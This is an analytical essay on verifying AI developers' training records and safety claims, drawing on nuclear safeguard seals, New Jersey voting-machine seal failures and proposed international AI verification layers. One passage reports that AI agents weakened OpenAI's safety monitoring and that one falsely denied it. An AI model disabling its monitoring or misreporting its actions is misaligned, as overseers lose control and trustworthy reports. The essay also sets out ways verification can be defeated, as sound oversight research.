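The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary includes this distinction in its definition of a dual system, in which two devices cover every plausible route for diverting material. The devices must be functionally independent and not share a "common tampering or failure mode". The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance. Duplicating a device with a similar one counts only as a backup. In a later edition, the IAEA (2022) shortened the entry and didn't spell out the requirements for independence, but still described dual measures as normal where material is difficult to verify.

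The same test can apply to AI records, though this is an inference. Hardware attestation and reruns of customers' requests both guard against customers being given a model that never took the hazard test. Attestation relies on a key inside a chip, while reruns rely on recomputing answers, so together they are close to a dual system. They would stop being independent if the verifier reran the requests on a machine it trusted only because of the same kind of attestation.

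The IAEA's seals also show how an improvement can create a new shared part. Its metal cap seal has been in use in various forms for over 50 years, according to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021). The seal consists of a wire loop and a copper and brass cap with unique markings inside. To check it fully, an inspector has to cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. The agency verified 27,900 seals from nuclear facilities in 2021.

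Its replacement, the field-verifiable passive seal, is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. An inspector checks the seal on the spot with a handheld reader, which compares it with reference photographs and automatically records who attached and checked it, where and when. The agency planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals.

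Inspectors get results sooner, and the automatic record probably makes it harder to report a check that never took place. But thousands of seals now depend on one type of reader and its software. A fault in either could affect all of them, which is a reason to keep cameras or a different type of seal at the most important sites. An electronic seal that continuously monitors its own loop would fail for different reasons, but someone who can remove the door's hinges could get past both seals.

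Even with this experience, the IAEA can't always quantify the protection. Richter notes that nobody can determine a detection probability for facilities where inspectors make only qualitative measurements or none. The 70% and the one-in-ten common cause above are hypothetical. An AI verifier will rarely be able to calculate its combined detection rate, but it can list what each layer depends on and check for dependencies that layers share.

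### When layers disagree

With three layers, the verifier has to decide how many alarms are enough to act on. The table assumes that the layers are independent.

| Act when | Alterations caught | Honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer raises an alarm | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| At least two do | 78.4% | 0.12% |
| All three do | 34.3% | 0.0008% |

Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 records, 10 of which have been altered. If it acts on any alarm, it will catch nearly all 10 but accuse about 58 honest developers. If it requires two alarms, it will catch about 8 and accuse about one honest developer. False alarms can have common causes too. A driver update that changes how chips round numbers could make several checks fail at once, so two alarms may be weaker evidence than they seem.

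Counting alarms makes sense only when the layers test for the same thing. If the log and the replays are clean but the chips used far more power than the declared run needed, all three results can be correct, because the declared run may be genuine and a second run may have taken place alongside it. A rule that required two alarms would miss the second run, because only the power meter could detect it.

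It therefore seems better to treat any alarm as a reason for an inexpensive follow-up and to save penalties for confirmed results. The IAEA works similarly. Under its 2001 glossary, the result of a dual system is acceptable only if both devices worked as specified, their data confirm the operator's declarations and there is no evidence of tampering. If a camera recorded nothing because the lights failed, the result isn't a pass, and the agency takes follow-up actions it has already set out for that facility. The glossary adds that an anomaly doesn't necessarily mean material is missing, and that inspectors ultimately settle the matter by verifying the material itself.

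For the example run, the agreed responses might look like this:

| Conflicting results | Possible innocent cause | Possible tampering | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is intact, but one replay fails | A silent chip error | A false training step | Replay that stretch on other chips, along with the stretches on either side |
| Replays pass, but a stored file no longer matches its hash | A damaged disk | Someone edited the file later | Compare it with a copy held elsewhere |
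| The log and replays pass, but power use is too high | Crashed jobs or repeated calculations | A hidden run | Account for the chip-hours and examine memory snapshots |
| Technical checks pass, but an employee reports a hidden run | A mistake or a grudge | A run on undeclared chips | Look for independent confirmation |

If these steps are not enough, Baker and colleagues suggest further responses, in increasing order of cost: asking for clarification, carrying out a focused investigation, demanding narrow but more intrusive checks, temporarily pausing computing clusters and imposing partial penalties. They note that a developer's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation of the procedure, and that nuclear inspectors can presume such a refusal indicates a more serious violation.

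The parties should agree on all this before the first check, for much the same reason that an evaluator should register a hazard test before running it. Once the results are in, a developer with a valuable model to release will argue that the layer that raised the alarm is the unreliable one, and a verifier who wants to avoid a confrontation may agree. Fixed rules also protect an honest developer from losing months of work because of one faulty sensor. Research on verification often stops before this stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that it treats detection as the endpoint and doesn't specify what response would deter violations.

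### Six layers for international agreements

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, have the most developed proposal for combining layers. It is meant for rival countries that want to check each other's use of thousands of AI chips. Each layer contains a method for every route a cheat could take, so a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. If three layers each covered a different route, a cheat would have to defeat only one of them.

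| Layer | Evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The most direct view of the computing | Severe security problems and suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
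| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with replays | Can be added to existing chips | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programs | Voluntary reports from staff | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers to inspectors' questions | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | May work without the other side's cooperation | Hard for third parties to verify |

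"Verifying International Agreements on AI" describes its six layers as "largely independent". If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a hidden run and they were fully independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the six would act as two layers and miss it 25% of the time. Tracing what the layers share gives some idea of which figure is closer.

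#### Declarations

Every technical layer compares its evidence with what the developer declared about its models, data, code and chips, and the whistleblower program uses the same declarations. This dependence is often harmless because the layers are supposed to expose false declarations. It is dangerous when a declaration is accurate but covers the wrong thing. If the agreement requires a poorly designed hazard test, all the layers could correctly confirm that the developer ran it. Baker and colleagues leave the design of good rules to separate research. Intelligence agencies depend least on declarations because they can look for activities that nobody has declared.

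#### Analysis clusters

Network taps and analog sensors would probably send their data to small computing clusters that both sides trust. Records from the chips' security features could go to the same clusters. A bug in the analysis software could then disable all three technical layers, even if every tap and sensor worked.

The verifier may also want its cluster to use the same type of chip as the developer, so that it can repeat the developer's calculations closely. A flaw hidden in that type of chip would then affect both the original work and the check. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on another supplier's chips, or comparing the results with a model of how the chip should behave. Software could also fully imitate the chip, but one of their interviewees warned that this could take around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small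 samples.

#### Suppliers and hardware keys

The on-chip layer depends on the companies that design and manufacture the chips. The other two technical layers can use simpler devices from suppliers the verifier trusts, so a flaw in an AI chip need not affect the sensors. This is probably the best argument that the technical layers are independent, provided the analysis clusters don't use the same chips.

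Within the on-chip layer, two signatures may offer less protection than they appear to. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier receives one signed report from an Intel processor and another from an Nvidia GPU. The verifier needs both because each covers a different part of the machine, so a failure in either can invalidate the result. SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to the machines recently broke Nvidia's GPU attestation through a weakness in the processors it relies on. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protection, so attestation is a weak layer when the machine's owner might be the attacker.

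In the example, this one weakness could undermine the signed hazard-test score, the proof that customers receive the tested model and any log that relies on the hardware to keep its keys secret. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some with software updates, but flaws in the hardware itself usually remain for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

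Keys can also cause one layer to interfere with another. The chips' security features encrypt data passing between chips, so a network tap can't read it. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some keys to devices that the developer supervises, or using the encryption only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. The first option makes both layers depend on keeping another shared secret, and the second reduces what the on-chip layer can observe.

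#### The same people

Whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence sources all depend on somebody who knows about the violation. If only five loyal employees know about a hidden run, as automation could make possible, all three weaken at once. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone might remove this behavior, but that person would then also know about the plan.

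Several layers can also fail together when a violation is small. For small-scale use of a powerful model, Baker and colleagues doubt the analog sensors because their margin of error is too large, and the layers that rely on people because so few would be involved. That leaves the chips' security features and the network taps, which have conflicting encryption requirements. Baker and colleagues intend their proposal only for large-scale computing.

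Some connections between layers add protection that the simple multiplication doesn't capture, because the personnel layers can make the technical ones less likely to fail. To plant a flaw in a chip, a government would need engineers and factory staff, any of whom might report it. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that changing an existing design requires several approvals, so many people at a chip company would normally know about it.

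The claim that the layers are independent seems reasonable for a technical layer paired with one that relies on people, but it is harder to defend for two layers of the same kind. A verifier who could use only two layers would probably gain more from a sensor and a whistleblower program than from two kinds of sensor that send their data to the same cluster. A developer that owns the building, maintains the machines and pays the staff would still have some influence over both the sensor and the program.

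### Removing a shared part

One way to reduce common causes of failure is to redesign the system so that it doesn't need a shared part. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to do this for network taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They cite a survey of techniques for checking chips for hidden flaws, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This is close to the packaging engineers' assumption about seals. They designed a device in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor, rather than combining several techniques to make one chip trustworthy.

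It would sit on the connections between a data center and the outside world. The aim is to make the results of a hidden run very hard to smuggle out, even if the run itself goes unnoticed:

1. The device hashes the contents of everything that enters or leaves, and the developer stores the originals.
2. It replaces arbitrary values in the data's addressing information, which could carry secret messages, with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also adjusts the timing of the data, since delays can carry messages too.
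3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the developer a copy of the same light signal, so the developer can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching originals to a separate, secure facility for checking.

If the developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

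The design removes the need for a jointly trusted processor in the device, but it still relies on other shared parts. Someone has to watch the building so that nobody carries out a disk or installs another cable. The secure facility also has to repeat the calculations correctly, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They have published a specification but not yet built a demonstration device, which they expect to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

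### What remains unbuilt

Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their six layers have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their list of major gaps includes:

- **Chips:** open and thoroughly vetted designs for the security features, a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and adoption by the leading manufacturers
- **Network taps:** suitable taps, and software to analyze the traffic
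- **Analog sensors:** suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, better estimates of how much power a given job should use, and tests that recognize data or code designed to fool a replay
- **Analysis:** small clusters that both sides can physically secure

The list covers only selected technical problems, so leaving out the personnel layers doesn't mean they are finished. In early 2025, most of the listed problems were receiving little or no work. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilot versions, asking the best available attackers to break them, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers. That order matters for common-cause failures because a weakness costs little to fix in a prototype but would affect millions of devices at once if it were found after they were installed.

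Researchers have since tested some of the parts, including sensors that detect training from a chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) classified 20 mechanisms by how close they were to practical use. Most of the readily feasible ones supported monitoring or administrative enforcement. But the ones most needed for international agreements, including meters built into chips and proofs of training, were still in research and development.

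## When the developer is also the verifier

A drug manufacturer seals its bottles against tampering by outsiders. It wants buyers to notice a broken seal, because it would lose customers and might face lawsuits if someone poisoned the capsules. An AI developer whose model scored 61% on a hazard test with a 60% limit may not want anyone to notice that its training record was altered. The record therefore needs protection from the developer itself, which writes it, stores it and employs the people who check it.

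### One company, five tasks

A seal's use protocol involves many separate jobs, which Johnston lists in a report quoted in CITP Blog's *What an expert on seals has to say*. For AI records, they fall roughly into five tasks. A dishonest developer that did all five could misuse each of them:

| Task | What the developer could do | Why the record would still look sound |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indicators | Pick ones that cannot detect the cheating it has in mind, such as a log without replays | The log passes every check that applies to it |
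| Applying them | Record a false score | The hash and signature match the false score |
| Inspecting them | Give the job to someone untrained, overworked or loyal | A report says that an inspection took place |
| Interpreting the results | Blame a failed replay on a chip error | Chips do make such errors |
| Responding | Correct the file quietly and release the model | Nobody outside hears about the alarm |

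Moving one task to an outsider may achieve little if the developer keeps the next one. Suppose an independent inspector catches 90% of false records, but the developer controls the findings and discloses one in ten. The public would learn about only 9% of the false records. The inspector's skill also doesn't help if the developer has chosen an indicator that cannot reveal the problem.

### What self-checking can still do

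A developer that checks its own record can still catch tampering that management wants to know about, such as an outsider swapping a checkpoint or an employee changing "filter off" to "filter on" to hide a mistake. Against these threats, the developer is in much the same position as the drug manufacturer. It can give the log's keys to a team that does no training and have someone else compare the hashes.

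Self-checking can also commit the company to evidence that it may later regret having. Managers who are honest in March may have a reason to cheat in June, when their model is ready and a competitor has just released one. If outsiders already hold the log's latest hash, a rewritten version given to a court or regulator won't match it. The company could still destroy the log, but the outsiders would know it had existed.

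A whistleblower benefits too. Companies can dismiss a leaked document as a forgery, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it is. But if an employee copies the "filter off" entry, along with the few hashes that link it to a published root, anyone can confirm the entry is genuine. The same check protects the developer from invented entries.

An AI agent is a less familiar kind of insider. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

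No outsider broke in, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that a manager wanted less monitoring. The company therefore had every reason to look for the problem, and self-checking works best when the developer has that motive. But self-checking works only if the agent cannot edit the monitoring software or its logs, and the false denial is a good reason not to accept an agent's own report in place of an inspection.

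Another difficulty is that outsiders usually learn about such cases from the company. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House's AI task force had told companies to report rogue behavior by their systems. A company can report only the behavior it detects, so an outsider who sees no report can't tell whether there was no rogue behavior or the company missed it.

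### New Jersey's voting machines

In New Jersey, the officials who ran elections also chose the seals on the voting machines and organized the inspection of those seals. A lawsuit that began in 2004 gave outsiders an unusual chance to test this work. The plaintiffs wanted the state to stop using the Sequoia AVC Advantage, a machine that kept no paper ballot that a voter could check, so someone who replaced its software could move votes from one candidate to another. The plaintiffs' expert witness was Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University.

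After some New Jersey voting machines reported incorrect party totals in the February 2008 presidential primary, election officials asked Princeton researchers to investigate. The officials withdrew the request in March under legal pressure from the manufacturer, Sequoia (Mark, 2008, *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure*). Sequoia argued that an outside analysis would violate the county's license, and said it already gave its code to accredited laboratories and state governments for testing (eWeek, *Court Muddies Sequoia E-voting Evaluation*). A court order eventually gave Appel's team a month with the hardware and source code. The team reported that the machines were vulnerable to a wide variety of attacks (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2009, *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*).

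#### Four sets of seals

Until 2008, the main seal on New Jersey's voting machines was a plastic strap on the cartridge that stored the votes. CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* reports that poll workers had to write down each seal's serial number, but dozens of precinct reports showed that they forgot about half the time. Comparing the numbers could therefore have caught at most about half of swapped seals. Counties also reused serial numbers, so a tamperer could obtain a fresh seal with the right number. On the machine that Appel examined, the seal was missing from the cover over the vote-counting software, probably because a repairman had removed it to change the batteries.

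The state responded with more seals. The State of New Jersey's *Statement on Report from Professor Andrew Appel* (October 2008) compared them to the seals that airlines put on planes after the September 11 attacks. It also said that no court had overturned a New Jersey election because of an error or fraud involving the machines' accuracy. That is weak evidence of security, because a losing candidate had no paper ballots to recount.

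| Introduced | Seals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | A plastic strap | The software's cover opened without disturbing it |
| Autumn 2008 | The strap, three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap | Appel defeated them all after about a day |
| January 2009 | New vinyl tape, a padlock seal and a screw cap | Appel defeated them all in a day or two |
| March 2009 | Six kinds of seal in nine places, with glue added to some | Johnston showed the court that all could still be defeated |

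Appel had no experience defeating seals. He bought samples for about 50 cents or more each and practiced in his basement, he writes in *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* on the CITP Blog. In a post on Freedom to Tinker, he describes demonstrating his results on the January 2009 seals in court, and says the inspections most states used would almost certainly have missed the tampering.

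The state introduced the last set of seals in the middle of the trial. It appeared to follow the packaging rule by combining more indicators and changing them, but it changed them only after an outsider had defeated the previous ones, and the new seals were no harder to defeat. CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, March 2009* (2011) quotes the judge's summary of Johnston's testimony. Johnston had never seen so many seals on one system, and knew of at most three in high-security uses such as nuclear safeguards. He thought that so many seals substantially reduced security because inspectors could not give any of them enough attention. The glue also made inspection harder because it dried differently each time, so inspectors had no normal appearance to compare it with.

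Johnston estimated that inspecting the seals would cost more than $100,000 per election for the state's 10,000 machines. Each kind of seal would also need its own training materials.

#### A protocol on paper

In February 2010, Judge Linda Feinberg allowed the state to keep using the machines but ordered it to write a seal-use protocol that included training and proper records of serial numbers. CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011* reports that the state missed the July deadline and then submitted a sketch, which the court rejected. The court also found a longer September version inadequate. In October, the state asked for another year, which it received. It also proposed new procedures that it wanted the court to keep from the plaintiffs' experts. By March 2011, the judge had not decided whether the state had complied.

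In *Studies of Voting Technology*, Appel concludes that New Jersey's seal protocols were "not at all effective". He was a witness for one side, but the court saw the seals fail and agreed that a protocol was missing. In the appeal, *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J Christie*, the state said it had since trained 143 county employees, checked their criminal records and begun tracking every machine and its seals by computer. The appeals court upheld the use of the machines, according to Law360's *NJ Can Use Paperless E-Voting Machines, Court Says*.

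#### Who needs the assurance

Better training would not have solved the main problem, which Appel describes in CITP Blog's *Why seals can't secure elections*. Election officials work for a government that voters may remove from office. Corrupt officials could hire corrupt inspectors, or deliberately hire incompetent ones and leave them untrained. Even if every official is honest, the losing candidates and the public need to see that the election was fair, and a seal that only the officials know how to inspect cannot show them that.

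Appel contrasts this with a typical polling place of the 1890s. Representatives of all the parties looked inside the ballot box to make sure it was empty. They stayed near it all day, with a bell ringing whenever someone inserted a ballot, and then watched the count. Nobody had to trust any one person, and the box needed no seals.

He thought a modern system of seals would need something similar. The state would have to explain its choice of seals publicly and let witnesses from the parties learn how to inspect them. He knew of nowhere that had tried this and wasn't sure it was practical. A reader of the post suggested that at least three witnesses, nominated by the candidates or their parties, could each attach their own seal and later check it. Requiring three would make it harder for a loser to void an election by falsely reporting a broken seal.

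#### The erased logs

A local primary in June 2011 also tested the county's digital records. *NJ election cover-up* (Appel, 2011) recounts the case largely through the judge's own summary. In the official count, Ernest and Cynthia Zirkle lost with 9 and 10 votes, against 34 and 33 for their opponents. But more than 28 voters swore they had voted for the Zirkles. The county's election administrator said she had accidentally swapped the candidates' positions when programming the machine, and the technicians who tested it had missed the mistake.

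Technicians attach the seals after those tests, so even perfect seals would have protected a machine that already assigned votes to the wrong people. A valid signature can protect a false hazard score in the same way. Voters exposed the error with evidence from outside the county's record.

The court ordered the county to let Appel inspect the laptop used for the programming. When he opened its event logs on August 17, the earliest entry was from the previous afternoon. A county computer analyst said he had worked on the laptop on August 16, found it slow and deleted some temporary files. He had also deleted the event logs. The judge thought a programming mistake was the most likely explanation for the wrong result but suspected that something improper had happened. He ordered a new election.

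If the laptop had regularly sent hashes of its logs to the court or to another county, the deletion would have been obvious, though only a full copy would have shown what the logs contained. The judge also recommended that the criminal division of the state attorney general's office investigate. Lawyers from another division of that office had defended the county's election board in the case, but the judge believed the two divisions were separate enough. The same question arises when a company's safety team reports to the executives who want to release the model.

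### When the suspect owns the building

Nuclear safeguards have the same division between guarding against strangers and checking the owner. A country's domestic safeguards protect its nuclear material from thieves, saboteurs and disloyal employees. International safeguards check whether the country itself is keeping its promises. In *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, Johnston and Maerli (2003) argue that people confuse the two because they share a name and some equipment. The last row of the table is an inference.

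| | Domestic safeguards | International safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected party | An individual or a small group | The host country |
| Resources for cheating | Usually modest | Those of a whole nation |
| Owner of the site and the material | The party that wants them protected | The suspected party |
| Staff who help to cheat | Disloyal to their employer | Often loyal and following orders |
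| Usual response time | Seconds to minutes | Months or longer |
| Closest AI case | A developer guards its log against hackers | A regulator checks the developer's log |

Johnston and Maerli estimate that a country can have between a million and a billion times the people and money of a small group. They argue that fences and guards at a nuclear plant don't help international inspectors, because the guards work for the country under inspection. They also question the IAEA's practice at the time of leaving its measuring equipment at the sites between visits, protected only by seals. Some of those seals came from the US domestic program with very minor changes.

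An AI regulator could make the same mistake by relying on the developer's access controls and security staff. These may be excellent at keeping hackers out, but if management orders a change to the log, the staff with permission to edit it will probably comply.

Even installing a seal can be a problem. A host country may not want foreigners to handle its nuclear containers, so its own employees sometimes have to attach the seals while inspectors watch. An AI developer might similarly insist that only its engineers install monitoring software on the training machines. In 2003, Johnston and Maerli knew of no seal designed to reveal the installer's hidden motives, though they thought such seals were possible.

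Reporting also works differently. A domestic security employee who finds a problem has to tell supervisors, who may look bad because of it. International inspectors are employed to find problems, so in theory their supervisors want to hear about them. But accusing a country has political consequences, which raises the standard of evidence. Countries that broke the rules also faced no predetermined penalties, and could stall, bargain or promise to improve.

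The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty for an AI regulator dealing with a company in its own country. Unlike an international inspector, a court can order a search or punish executives who lie. The comparison fits better when a government runs the AI project or protects the company. Ansari found a similar divide in a review of 20 ways to govern deployed AI systems. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but treating them as ready assumes that the company cooperates. None was adequate when the company running the model had the resources of a state.

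### Taking tasks away from the developer

Several remedies move part of the work to someone else. None covers all five tasks:

| Remedy | What the developer can no longer do alone | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cosigners | Rewrite the log after the fact | Log something false |
| Tests that the verifier chooses | Pick easy questions or convenient steps | Give customers a different model |
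| Jointly inspected equipment | Tamper with the measuring device before or after installation | Use machines that the device doesn't cover |
| Auditors that it neither chooses nor pays | Pick a lenient judge | Withhold information from the auditor |
| Protected staff reporting | Keep every alarm inside the company | Limit the secret to a few loyal people |

Cosigning is the easiest to introduce because the cosigners see only hashes. Equipment that every party inspects, such as the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose, takes much more work.

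The choice of auditor matters for the same reason as the choice of test run. Suppose a model is borderline, and each qualified auditor has a 20% chance of approving it. If a regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can privately consult five and hire whichever is most favorable, the chance that at least one would approve it is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

This assumes that the auditors judge independently. Every one of them could be honest, and the public would still get a misleading result.

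After the developer has chosen an auditor, paying that auditor adds pressure to conceal failures. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If reporting a serious failure has a 60% chance of ending the contract, it costs the auditor an average of $15 million in lost fees. If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh that loss. A regulator could remove most of the pressure by collecting a fee from all developers, paying auditors from the common fund and fixing the length of each appointment.

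Whether anyone on staff reports a false record depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each employee who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 such employees and less than 10% with five. Protection from dismissal and a confidential channel could raise that 2% chance. Developers can also lower it, and according to Baker and colleagues, leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers in some cases.

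A sensible first combination might be cosigners, a verifier that randomly picks the replay positions and test questions, and a protected reporting channel for employees. These need little new hardware. The cosigners keep the developer from revising its account, the random checks test whether the account is true, and employees may know about work the account leaves out.

### Secrecy, cost and captured auditors

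Developers may object that outsiders could leak their weights, data or methods. This serious concern is a reason to test models inside enclaves where the auditor never sees the weights, but it is a weaker reason to keep the checking procedure secret. New Jersey asked to hide its proposed protocol from the plaintiffs' experts, who would have been the people best able to find its mistakes. The case also shows that disclosure can be limited. Johnston's public report on the seals did not describe in detail how his team defeated them, and the court let Appel's team publish almost everything it learned about the machines.

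Whether a cost is acceptable depends partly on scale. Johnston estimates a cost of at least $10 per voting machine per election in New Jersey, which is a lot for a county that could use paper ballots instead. The sampled proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would cost only about 0.3% as much as the training run they check, if anyone can build them, though the whole system would cost more. An audit that delays a release by two months could cost a developer far more than the auditor's fee, so the auditor should do as much of the work as possible during training. Small developers could not afford all these checks, which is one reason to limit the strictest ones to the largest runs.

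A harder objection to answer is that outside auditors will eventually come to see things the developer's way. They depend on the developer's engineers for explanations, and some will hope to work for the developer. Assigning and rotating auditors helps, but few people understand frontier training, and many of them have worked for the companies they would audit.

AI developers could be checked by witnesses with opposing interests, as in the 1890s polling place. A regulator, an insurer and a group of competitors could each appoint an auditor. The competitors' auditor would have little reason to be lenient, but might raise false alarms to delay a rival or try to learn its secrets. Each auditor's evidence therefore has to be checkable by the others. If one auditor says the replay of steps 41,001 to 42,000 failed, the other two can repeat it. An auditor who says only that the company's safety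 culture seems poor may be right, but the others cannot test that claim in the same way.

### Audits under the White House accord

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord's four layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

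The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the following dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
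| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have compliance reviewed by a committee of independent board members |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This could help stop agents from interfering with their own monitoring, which companies have good reason to prevent.

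The accord protects much less against a company that wants to mislead outsiders. The company plans its own controls, sets up the team that monitors them and hires the auditor, whom it presumably also pays. Only inspection is partly external, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The board committee may be independent of management, but it is still part of the company. These arrangements are closer to domestic safeguards than to international ones.

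Proposals in Congress would shift more of the work from developers to outsiders. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

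A government evaluator would not depend on the developer for its next contract, but the government may have its own interests, such as staying ahead of other countries or using the model itself. The public would then have to rely on an official verifier, as New Jersey's voters did. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public needs to be able to oversee the government's reviews.
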